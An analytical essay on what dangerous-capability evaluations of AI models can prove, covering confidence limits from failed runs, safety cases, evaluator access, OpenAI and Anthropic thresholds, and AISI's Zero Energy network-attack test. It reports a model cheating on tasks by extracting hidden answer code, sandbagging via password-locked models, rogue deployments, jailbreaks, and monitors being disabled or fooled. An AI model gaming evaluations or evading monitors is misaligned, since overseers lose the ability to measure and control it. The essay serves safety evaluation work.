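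According to the second part of this conclusion, the company has a response that would defeat whatever the agents tried. That finding is much more useful than knowing only that the agents lack a guaranteed way to succeed. It is still conditional, because the company needs some reason to investigate. METR also based it on evidence about the agents of early 2026, which were noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and modelling adversaries than at engineering. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

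### No successes in sixty runs

For a claim of the second form, evaluators need to turn failed runs into an upper limit on the model's success rate. Suppose a model fails all 60 independent runs of a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.049. The evaluators can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 5 per cent, meaning that a model with a higher rate would fail all 60 runs less than 5 per cent of the time.

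After n independent tries without a success, the *rule of three* puts the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the success rate at about 3/n. But even a 5 per cent success rate makes success likely for someone who can keep trying. In 100 independent tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent.

| Runs without a success | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries, at that limit |
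|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Long agent tasks are expensive, so evaluators will rarely get far down this table.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests that count how often a model produces harmful output. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 100 prompts would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of producing none across all 520, but for a model that does so once in 1,000, the chance would be 59 per cent. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

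The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks safe and unsafe are equally likely. This regulator needs evidence that shifts the odds towards safe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model does harm on 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many, 915 prompts without harm are enough. If the unsafe rate is 0.01 per cent and the acceptable rate is again half that, the regulator needs 92,097.

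All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose the 60 runs are ten attempts at each of six tasks. If attempts at the same task always turn out alike, the evaluators have made only six independent observations, and the upper limit rises from 5 to 39 per cent. With a modest correlation of 0.1, a standard correction that Kaur describes divides the number of runs by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

This leaves about 32 effective runs and a limit of roughly 9 per cent.

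The limit also does not carry over to a different elicitation, so 60 failures with one prompt are little evidence that a better prompt would fail. If evaluators instead try 20 prompts three times each and all 60 runs fail, the average success rate across the prompts is still below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But an attacker needs only one good prompt, and the limit for any single prompt, based on its own three runs, is 63 per cent.

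When a skilled search finds no ability, that can be much stronger evidence than a long series of identical runs that finds none. Kaur treats an expert's whole campaign as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the answers to the last. Suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model does harm once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one once in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts, none producing harm, to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by only a third.

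To find out how often a procedure detects a dangerous capability, evaluators need a *positive control*, a model they know has the capability. Without one, a failed search may only mean that the evaluators searched poorly. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability in them. The password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained could serve as controls, at least for the skills the passwords hide.

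### From a failed test to a safe model

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines an *inability argument* as an attempt to prove that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were sufficiently motivated and faced no other obstacles. In a direct argument, evaluators test the action itself or something close to it. In an indirect one, they test for a skill that the action supposedly requires and, if the model lacks it, conclude that the model cannot perform the action.

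Inability arguments often appear in *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as an example the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm, however people modify or use it. Read literally, the claim covers every possible elicitation, including unlimited further training. The example also mentions training that makes the model refuse disallowed requests "across tested scenarios". These refusals cannot support so broad a claim, because a little fine-tuning often removes them.

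A more modest conclusion would be that the model will not cause the harm in the hands of certain people over a certain period. To get there from a failed test, evaluators need at least four premises:

1. The people in question will not get more out of the model than the testers could.
2. The model will not perform better in later use than the testers' results would lead one to expect.
3. A model that could cause the harm would also have succeeded at the test tasks.
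4. The test results, after allowing for statistical error, are below the level at which the harm becomes likely.

The first premise, that the testers outmatch the attackers, compares the two groups by their skill, time, money and access to the model. Twenty full-time specialists with the model's weights probably outmatch a lone criminal who has only a chat window, but probably not an intelligence service, and certainly not everyone who might work on a model whose weights are public.

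Few developers seem to make this comparison explicitly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses a framework that requires testers to use prompting, fine-tuning and tools so that they do not underestimate the model. The framework got half marks on this point because it does not explain why these efforts would be comprehensive enough or relate them to what attackers might do.

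The premise may also be true on the day of the test and false a year later, because attackers can use scaffolds and training methods invented after the test. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results get worse. Once the weights are public, the developer can still repeat the tests, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

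**Performance after the test.** The second premise is about the model. A model may do worse in a test than it is able to, in which case its score is not an upper limit on its ability. Even without that problem, the model will encounter situations in use that the test did not include. It may accumulate memory over weeks or gain access to new tools. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to one safety case, and rates as high in severity the objection that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give the deployed system a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked.

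Kaur makes this point in statistical terms. A test that produces no harmful outputs puts an upper bound on the rate of harm for inputs like those tested, but not for other inputs unless there is some reason to think the two are related. Kaur compared two sets of test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Nobody seems to have published a large collection of real attackers' prompts, so it is unclear whether the test prompts resemble those more closely.

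Indirect arguments depend especially on the third premise, that the evaluators tested the right tasks. For example, a model that cannot discover new software flaws might still break into a company with a stolen password. Evaluators therefore cannot conclude that it is unable to break in just because it lacks a skill that only one route requires.

Test tasks may also measure something other than the intended skill. One objection to the safety case just mentioned is that its narrow set of tests for *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, may instead measure how well the model acts as an agent. Another is that two of the claims rest on the same test method, so both could be wrong for the same reason. According to the paper, many of the objections would defeat a safety case based on inability alone, but they matter less here because this one relies heavily on oversight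 and other safeguards.

For the fourth premise, METR proposed a rule in its 2024 evaluation protocol. If the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's score includes the threshold, evaluators should keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval lies below it. Unless they reach that result, they should treat the model as above the threshold. They also have to correct for stopping as soon as they get the result they want, since an interval recalculated often enough may dip below the threshold by luck.

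### Evaluators are losing their upper bounds

In 2024 the argument could still rely heavily on the fourth premise. METR considered it unlikely that a model that scored below one hour on an early version of its time-horizon measure would pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophic harm. METR thought this would hold even if the developer released the model or trained a successor with up to four times as much effective computing power.

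By January 2025, METR had said that its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 could not establish robust bounds on the models' capabilities. The problem has since become more serious because models now succeed at most of the available tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR staff member, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded at over 80 per cent of METR's tasks. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval extended up to 60 hours because the model reliably failed too few tasks to constrain the estimate much from above.

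Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own tests. According to the essay, these tests had ruled out the next risk level for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of the scale. The company instead relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Their opinion is some evidence, but outsiders may well distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

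Later models were even harder to measure. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said this was "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", as quoted in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

GPT-5.6 Sol presented a different problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its test. The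 lower figure can't be treated as an upper bound, because the model may have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating.

Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive. The essay estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Models might also master the tasks before the tasks were finished. If progress continues at the same rate, the author expects that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. METR titled its November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

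No test can provide a reassuring upper bound on a capability the model has. According to the essay, a correct measurement of a sufficiently capable system will eventually be alarming.

### How large a safety margin?

When evaluators can still measure an upper bound, they can add a *safety margin* for what they have missed. Under METR's 2024 protocol, evaluators adjust the measured score for any further training or elicitation that might follow the decision before comparing it with the threshold.

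Suppose a developer has decided that a model with a time horizon of eight hours would need stronger precautions (the numbers are invented). The evaluators measure two hours, with a confidence interval that reaches 3.5 hours, and they expect that a year of outside effort could double the horizon. Doubling the upper end of the interval gives seven hours, just below the threshold. If outside effort could triple the horizon, the figure would be 10.5 hours, and the developer would have to take the precautions.

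The result therefore depends on a forecast of the elicitation gap, and there is little evidence to base one on. METR's further work on its GPT-4 agents improved them only a little, while changing two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A margin based on the first case would have been far too small for the second.

The margin also depends on the decision being made. If a developer will keep the weights secure and test again in three months, the margin has to cover three months of improvements in elicitation. If it is about to publish the weights, the margin has to cover everything people may do with them afterwards, including further fine-tuning, which METR specifically mentions for this case.

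### What evaluators need access to

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model cannot show what someone with its weights could do by fine-tuning it. The first premise of an inability argument therefore depends on the evaluator's access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that limited access can lead to *false negatives*, in which evaluators fail to detect a dangerous capability that the model has. Time matters too, and the paper reports that AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

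The European Union's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
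| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Substantial | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

By this standard, a developer should probably give outside evaluators the highest level of access if it wants to use their finding of no dangerous capability to justify releasing a model. Even the lowest level can include a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which removes one common cause of false negatives.

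Evaluators with more access might leak trade secrets or misuse a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer's employees have to spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures that are common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that allow certain analyses without handing over the weights.

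For its recent *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to four companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR says this depth of access, together with the breadth of its analysis, let it state a bound on risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. Much of the evidence concerned the companies' monitoring as well as the models. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught this almost immediately, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

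Readers may be unable to check conclusions that depend on such access. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

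## Which reading dangerous-capability thresholds need

Developers that promise extra precautions above some level of capability usually define that level with "can", "could" or "able to", which fit either reading. Readers have to work out what evaluators must show from the rest of the definition: who acts, against what, and how often they have to succeed.

### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. In OpenAI's summary, a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical one could introduce unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model has a Critical capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

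For cyberattacks, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find *zero-day* flaws, which the software's makers do not know about, and turn them into working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

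In both conditions the agent is the model on its own, and the environment is a hardened system, one whose owners have deliberately strengthened its security. "Many" is weaker than "every", so this wording is closer to elicited capability than to strategic ability. But OpenAI's wording does not specify how many systems are enough or how often the model must succeed against each. Suppose one model always gets into 30 of 100 hardened systems and never into the other 70, while another has a 30 per cent chance against each of the 100. Both have the same average success rate, but the first threatens only 30 of the owners, while the second threatens all 100 if it can keep trying.

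The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High threshold for cyber for requiring "automating" attacks, since AI might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automates their work. It also calls the Critical threshold extremely high.

OpenAI has since published a definition in which the agent is instead a person with a model. In May 2026 it released the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new document includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" in the risk of cyber offence. A model that cannot finish an attack alone could still lower those barriers a great deal, so evaluators who test only autonomous attacks would miss part of this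 risk.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the original version of Anthropic's framework tied each capability level to required protections. Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Its rewrite of 24 February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and four smaller revisions followed by July.

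Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | Who acts | Where | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical training, helped by a model | Not specified | Make or obtain a weapon and use it, with significant help from the model |
| New kinds of such weapon | A well-resourced team using a model | Not specified | Complete work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists |
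| Sabotage by a misaligned AI system | The AI system | Organisations that rely on it heavily and give it extensive access | Make a later global catastrophe much more likely, irreversibly |
| Automated research | AI models | Anthropic, for now | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress |

Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies if an AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage "if directed toward this goal". This condition is very close to Harding and Sharadin's question of whether a model would succeed if it tried. Anthropic adds "either deliberately or inadvertently", so a system counts even if nobody meant to direct it toward sabotage.

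This threshold also depends on the system's position in an organisation. The same weights could be above it when a company uses them to run much of its research and below it when they are used in a chat window. On Harding and Sharadin's narrow definition of a model, the threshold therefore applies to a model in a particular role rather than to the model itself. A developer could cross it just by giving an existing model more access.

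The threshold for automated research can be met without a capability test. Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI progress became twice as fast as the best sustained rate it had seen without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly explained much of the change. If normal progress multiplied "effective scale" by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by about 81. This evidence comes from what the models do in the one environment where Anthropic uses them. Using it doesn't require guessing what better elicitation would show, but it may come late, since the acceleration would already have begun or be close enough for Anthropic to expect it.

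None of the four definitions includes a success rate or an elicitation budget. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

### The Zero Energy test in detail

AISI's December 2026 test shows how hard it can be to match a result to a threshold. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, which The Jakarta Post reports took five months to design, build and secure. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without any hints.

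GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth short, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security reports that successful runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

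Besides the disabled safeguards and the lack of a security team, three other conditions favoured the models. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no login details.

AISI called this starting point "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside. It plans to fix the error and to test the inside and outside starting positions separately.

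The network also differed from most real ones in ways that could help either side. It was small, used no cloud services, and had no real users or old systems. Old systems and careless users often give attackers a way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

On the elicited reading, 12 successes in 12 attempts is a strong result. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. So with 95 per cent confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network, under these conditions, is at least about 78 per cent. Showing a rate of at least 80 per cent with the same confidence would have required 14 successes in 14 attempts.

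But more runs on the same network would reveal little about other networks. The 12 runs are all on one network, so they count as a single observation when estimating what share of hardened networks the model can take over. Even if AISI had picked this network at random from all hardened networks, one success would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model can take over at least 5 per cent of them.

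On the strategic reading, the answer depends on which behaviours of the environment count. If they include only what this network did during the tests, the models have at least a probabilistic form of strategic ability, because they carried out a policy that nearly always won. If they include a security team noticing the intrusion and disconnecting machines, the tests provide no evidence either way.

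Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that a security team could make a large difference. It compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate, shorter tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 100 per cent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94 and 85 per cent for the older model. But in evasion, the skill that would matter most against alert defenders, it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

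These figures may also help explain why one model always succeeded on Zero Energy while its predecessor never did. Small differences in reliability at each step compound over a long attack. If an attack has 30 steps and any failed step ends it, a model that gets through each step 94 per cent of the time completes only 16 per cent of attacks. Real agents can retry failed steps, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

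### Does the result support a "Critical" rating?

OpenAI rated both Astra models as Critical for cyber capability, and AISI said its findings supported that rating. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, AISI's reason was that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

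This fits OpenAI's second condition quite well. The models worked out a complete attack from only a high-level goal, with no route prepared for them. The test is much weaker evidence for the first condition, which concerns *many* real-world critical systems.

The word "hardened" is unclear in OpenAI's definition. AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but concluded that the model's capabilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular set a higher standard for its targets. But someone who has only OpenAI's definition cannot tell which standard applies, or therefore whether Irregular's result counts against the rating.

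A list of what the defenders may do would settle this. For instance, "hardened" could mean that the software is up to date and automated protection is running, or that a team watches the network day and night and may disconnect any machine within ten minutes. The Astra models have met the condition at least once under the first definition, apart from the missing updates and the better starting position. Nobody knows whether they meet it under the second.

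### What a person can do with a model's help

Zero Energy measured what the models did alone. Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Many of the thresholds above, however, are about people who use a model.

In ATL, a person and a model who work together form a *coalition*, and both names go inside the brackets. *Uplift* is the difference the model makes. The simplest formal version would be that the user and model together can bring about X while the user alone cannot:

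⟨⟨user, model⟩⟩ eventually X, but not ⟨⟨user⟩⟩ eventually X

This works for a model that contributes actions of its own, but badly for one that only gives advice. In the game where a guard locks a door out of sight and the agent gets one try, suppose an adviser can see the lock and calls out "left" or "right" before the agent picks. The adviser helps, but in basic ATL the agent already counts as having the strategy "pick whichever door is open", so adding the adviser to the coalition changes nothing.

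If only uniform strategies count, there is uplift, because the agent has no winning uniform strategy alone and the pair has one. But this still leaves out much of the advice people get from a language model. A chemistry student who asks how to plan a synthesis may already have all the facts and lack only the time or skill to combine them. In the logics of knowledge, she already knows everything that follows from those facts, so the formal uplift is again zero.

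In ATL, adding a member to a coalition never takes an ability away, because the original members can keep their old strategy, which already worked against anything the newcomer might do. But real people can do worse with a model than without one. It may give them a confident wrong answer that wastes a week of their work, and they may not know enough to ignore it.

Evaluators therefore measure uplift by experiment. In an *uplift study*, they randomly divide participants into two groups and give both the same task and time limit. One group can use the model and ordinary resources such as a search engine, while the other can use only the ordinary resources. The uplift is the difference between their success rates. For weapons, the task has to be a harmless substitute that requires similar skills.

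These studies can need many participants. In an invented example, 12 of 100 people succeed with the model and 5 of 100 without it. The estimated uplift is 7 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to +15. The model may therefore not help at all, or it may triple or quadruple the success rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, the evaluators would need nearly 250 people in each group.

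The choice of comparison group matters just as much. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic compares the team's abilities with those in a world where only the best AI models of 2023 are available. Suppose people succeed at some task 4 per cent of the time with models from 2023, and each later generation adds 3 points. Someone who compares each new model with the one before it will find an uplift of only 3 points every time. Measured against the 2023 models, the uplift after four generations is 12 points, from 4 to 16 per cent.

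The participants should also resemble the people the threshold describes. For the known kinds of weapon, Anthropic gives the example of people with undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, and a study could recruit them. For the new kinds, it has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Nobody can assemble a hundred such teams and divide them at random, so evaluators have to test parts of the work separately and argue that success at the parts would mean success at the whole.

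When a model succeeds without help, that result alone is enough to answer a small part of the uplift question. A person with no hacking skills would almost certainly fail to take over Zero Energy alone. If someone gave him GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's scaffold with the safeguards off, he would only have to start it and wait. His chance of success on that network would rise from about zero to at least 78 per cent, at a median cost of $168. For experts, the uplift would be lower costs and more targets, which the test does not estimate.

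### Early warnings

A developer that wants to know when to start preparing should test for elicited capability in an easy environment, such as an undefended network, and set a low success threshold. A false alarm leads to some extra testing and security work, but a missed warning may lead the developer to release a dangerous model without that work.

There is also a logical reason to start with easy environments. If an attacker has no strategy that works when the network's owners do nothing, it has none that works when they may do nothing or fight back. For elicited capability this is only a rule of thumb, because test results concern particular networks and security products occasionally contain flaws of their own. Still, a model that cannot take over an undefended network after serious elicitation is unlikely to take over a similar one with a security team.

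The favourable conditions in AISI's test therefore weaken a warning much less than they weaken a claim about real networks. OpenAI had acted on even weaker evidence when it scaled up its precautions because preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level.

A warning is most useful when it includes an estimate of how much time is left. AISI has found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, using similar figures, expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. The people who run an open model control its safeguards, so nobody can switch them off or back on by policy. Haigh therefore told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known flaws within hours rather than days. This advice makes sense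 even if he is right that the test does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

### Claims that safeguards are enough

Before releasing a model that has a dangerous capability, the developer needs a different kind of claim, about what the defenders can ensure. Showing that attackers failed in a test is not enough, for the same reasons that negative results are weak evidence in general. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it judges how likely severe harm is in actual deployment, "using threat models that take our safeguards into account". This makes the safeguards part of the attacker's environment.

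The developer is at a disadvantage because it has to choose its safeguards first, and attackers can then study them and look for a gap. It needs to show that one set of safeguards holds against every attack the attackers could find, which is a much stronger claim than that each known attack has a countermeasure.

OpenAI has tested one such safeguard against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it is an average over one collection of jailbreaks. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. The average also does not apply to an attacker who finds a jailbreak that works nearly every time. AISI reported in February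 2026 that it had an automated technique for generating *universal* jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

Refusals are only one safeguard. OpenAI also monitors conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which gives it a chance to respond after the attacker's first moves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes misuse as a relatively low-stakes problem for models available only through a developer's service, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light first and the developer can then withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can no longer make that move. The commentary also objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

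Anthropic's recommended standard is closer to a formal claim. For the known kinds of weapon, a developer should make a strong argument that users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the developer's products or steal the weights. In symbols, one could write:

for every actor a in T: P(a causes the harm with the model) − P(a causes the harm without it) ≤ ε

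T is the set of attackers that the developer has to consider, and ε is the largest increase it may accept. Like the mixed reading, the formula combines "every" with a probability, but it does so on the defenders' side. Anthropic gives no number for ε, only the word "significantly". A limit for each attacker is also incomplete without the number of attackers. If ε is one in a thousand and a thousand attackers try, the model could account for one additional catastrophe on average.

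Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but says that it cannot make guarantees about "an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". One of its goals, which offers a practical substitute for a guarantee, is for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined. If it succeeds, a failed search by those testers would be decent evidence that attackers of similar skill would fail too, but weak evidence that a major state's intelligence service would.

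### Relying on an AI system for protection

The demands are highest when people depend on an AI system to stop someone else. Anthropic's plans for the automated-research threshold include recording all critical activity in its AI development and having AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. The adversaries may know how the search works, and some may be copies of the model that carries it out.

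A high detection rate on past incidents is not very informative for such a monitor, because an insider who can test ideas against a copy of it will look for behaviour that it misses. A monitor that performs very well on ordinary cases might, like KataGo, still lose badly to an adversary trained against it. The developer needs a single monitoring policy with an acceptable detection rate against every adversary the developer has to consider.

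The best available evidence comes from people paid to defeat the monitor. AISI has a team that attacks the internal monitors of frontier AI companies. As with the adversaries in Go, a successful attack puts an upper limit on what the monitor guarantees, while failed attacks can only slowly build developers' confidence.

The same success rate can therefore justify opposite decisions about the same model. Breaking into 60 per cent of a varied set of test networks is ample reason to restrict access to the model. But nobody should leave it in charge of a hospital's network if it successfully defends only 60 per cent of the test networks against typical attacks, because real attackers will choose the method that works.

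### Limiting the worst case

An obvious objection to requiring success in every environment is that every plan fails in some environment. An attacker fails if the network's owner may unplug it, and a defender fails if the attacker may guess every password by luck or bribe everyone who guards the building. If "every environment" includes these cases, the answer to "can the system do X?" is always no, and running an evaluation is pointless.

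The reply is that the set of environments can be limited by a *threat model*, a description of who or what might cause harm, with what resources and in which ways. "Every environment" then means every environment consistent with that description. Anthropic's recommendations contain such limits, and they widen as the stakes rise:

| Threshold | Attackers against whom the safeguards should hold |
|---|---|
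| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individual users and relatively small teams |
| New kinds of such weapon | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups, including any that steal or modify the weights |
| Automated research | Teams backed by the most powerful states, and malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive |

With this list, the question is no longer trivial. A safeguard that holds against small teams may fail against a state, and investigators can look for evidence of either. Because any attacker might guess a password by luck, a limit on the probability of harm works better than a demand for certainty.

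The list of attackers can also depend on politics. For its two most demanding standards, Anthropic excludes attackers bound by a credible safety regime, since they would not need to be treated as threats to each other's weights. If two rival states joined such a regime, inadequate locks and passwords could become adequate without anyone changing them.

Using a threat model does shift much of the argument to what the threat model should include. A developer that wants a favourable verdict can leave out a difficult attacker, and even an honest developer will overlook things. AISI's network had a carefully reviewed security design, but AISI did not know about the error in its router until it ran the test. An analysis based on the design documents would have excluded the position from which both Astra models started.

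One partial remedy is to report verdicts for several sets of environments, each containing the one before. For an attack on a company, these might be an undefended network, then any network with at most automated protection, at most a security team during office hours, or at most a team that is always on duty. An attacker's strategic ability can only shrink as the sets grow. The useful finding is where it disappears, or the last point that anyone has tested. For the Astra models, that is a single network with automated protection and nobody on duty.
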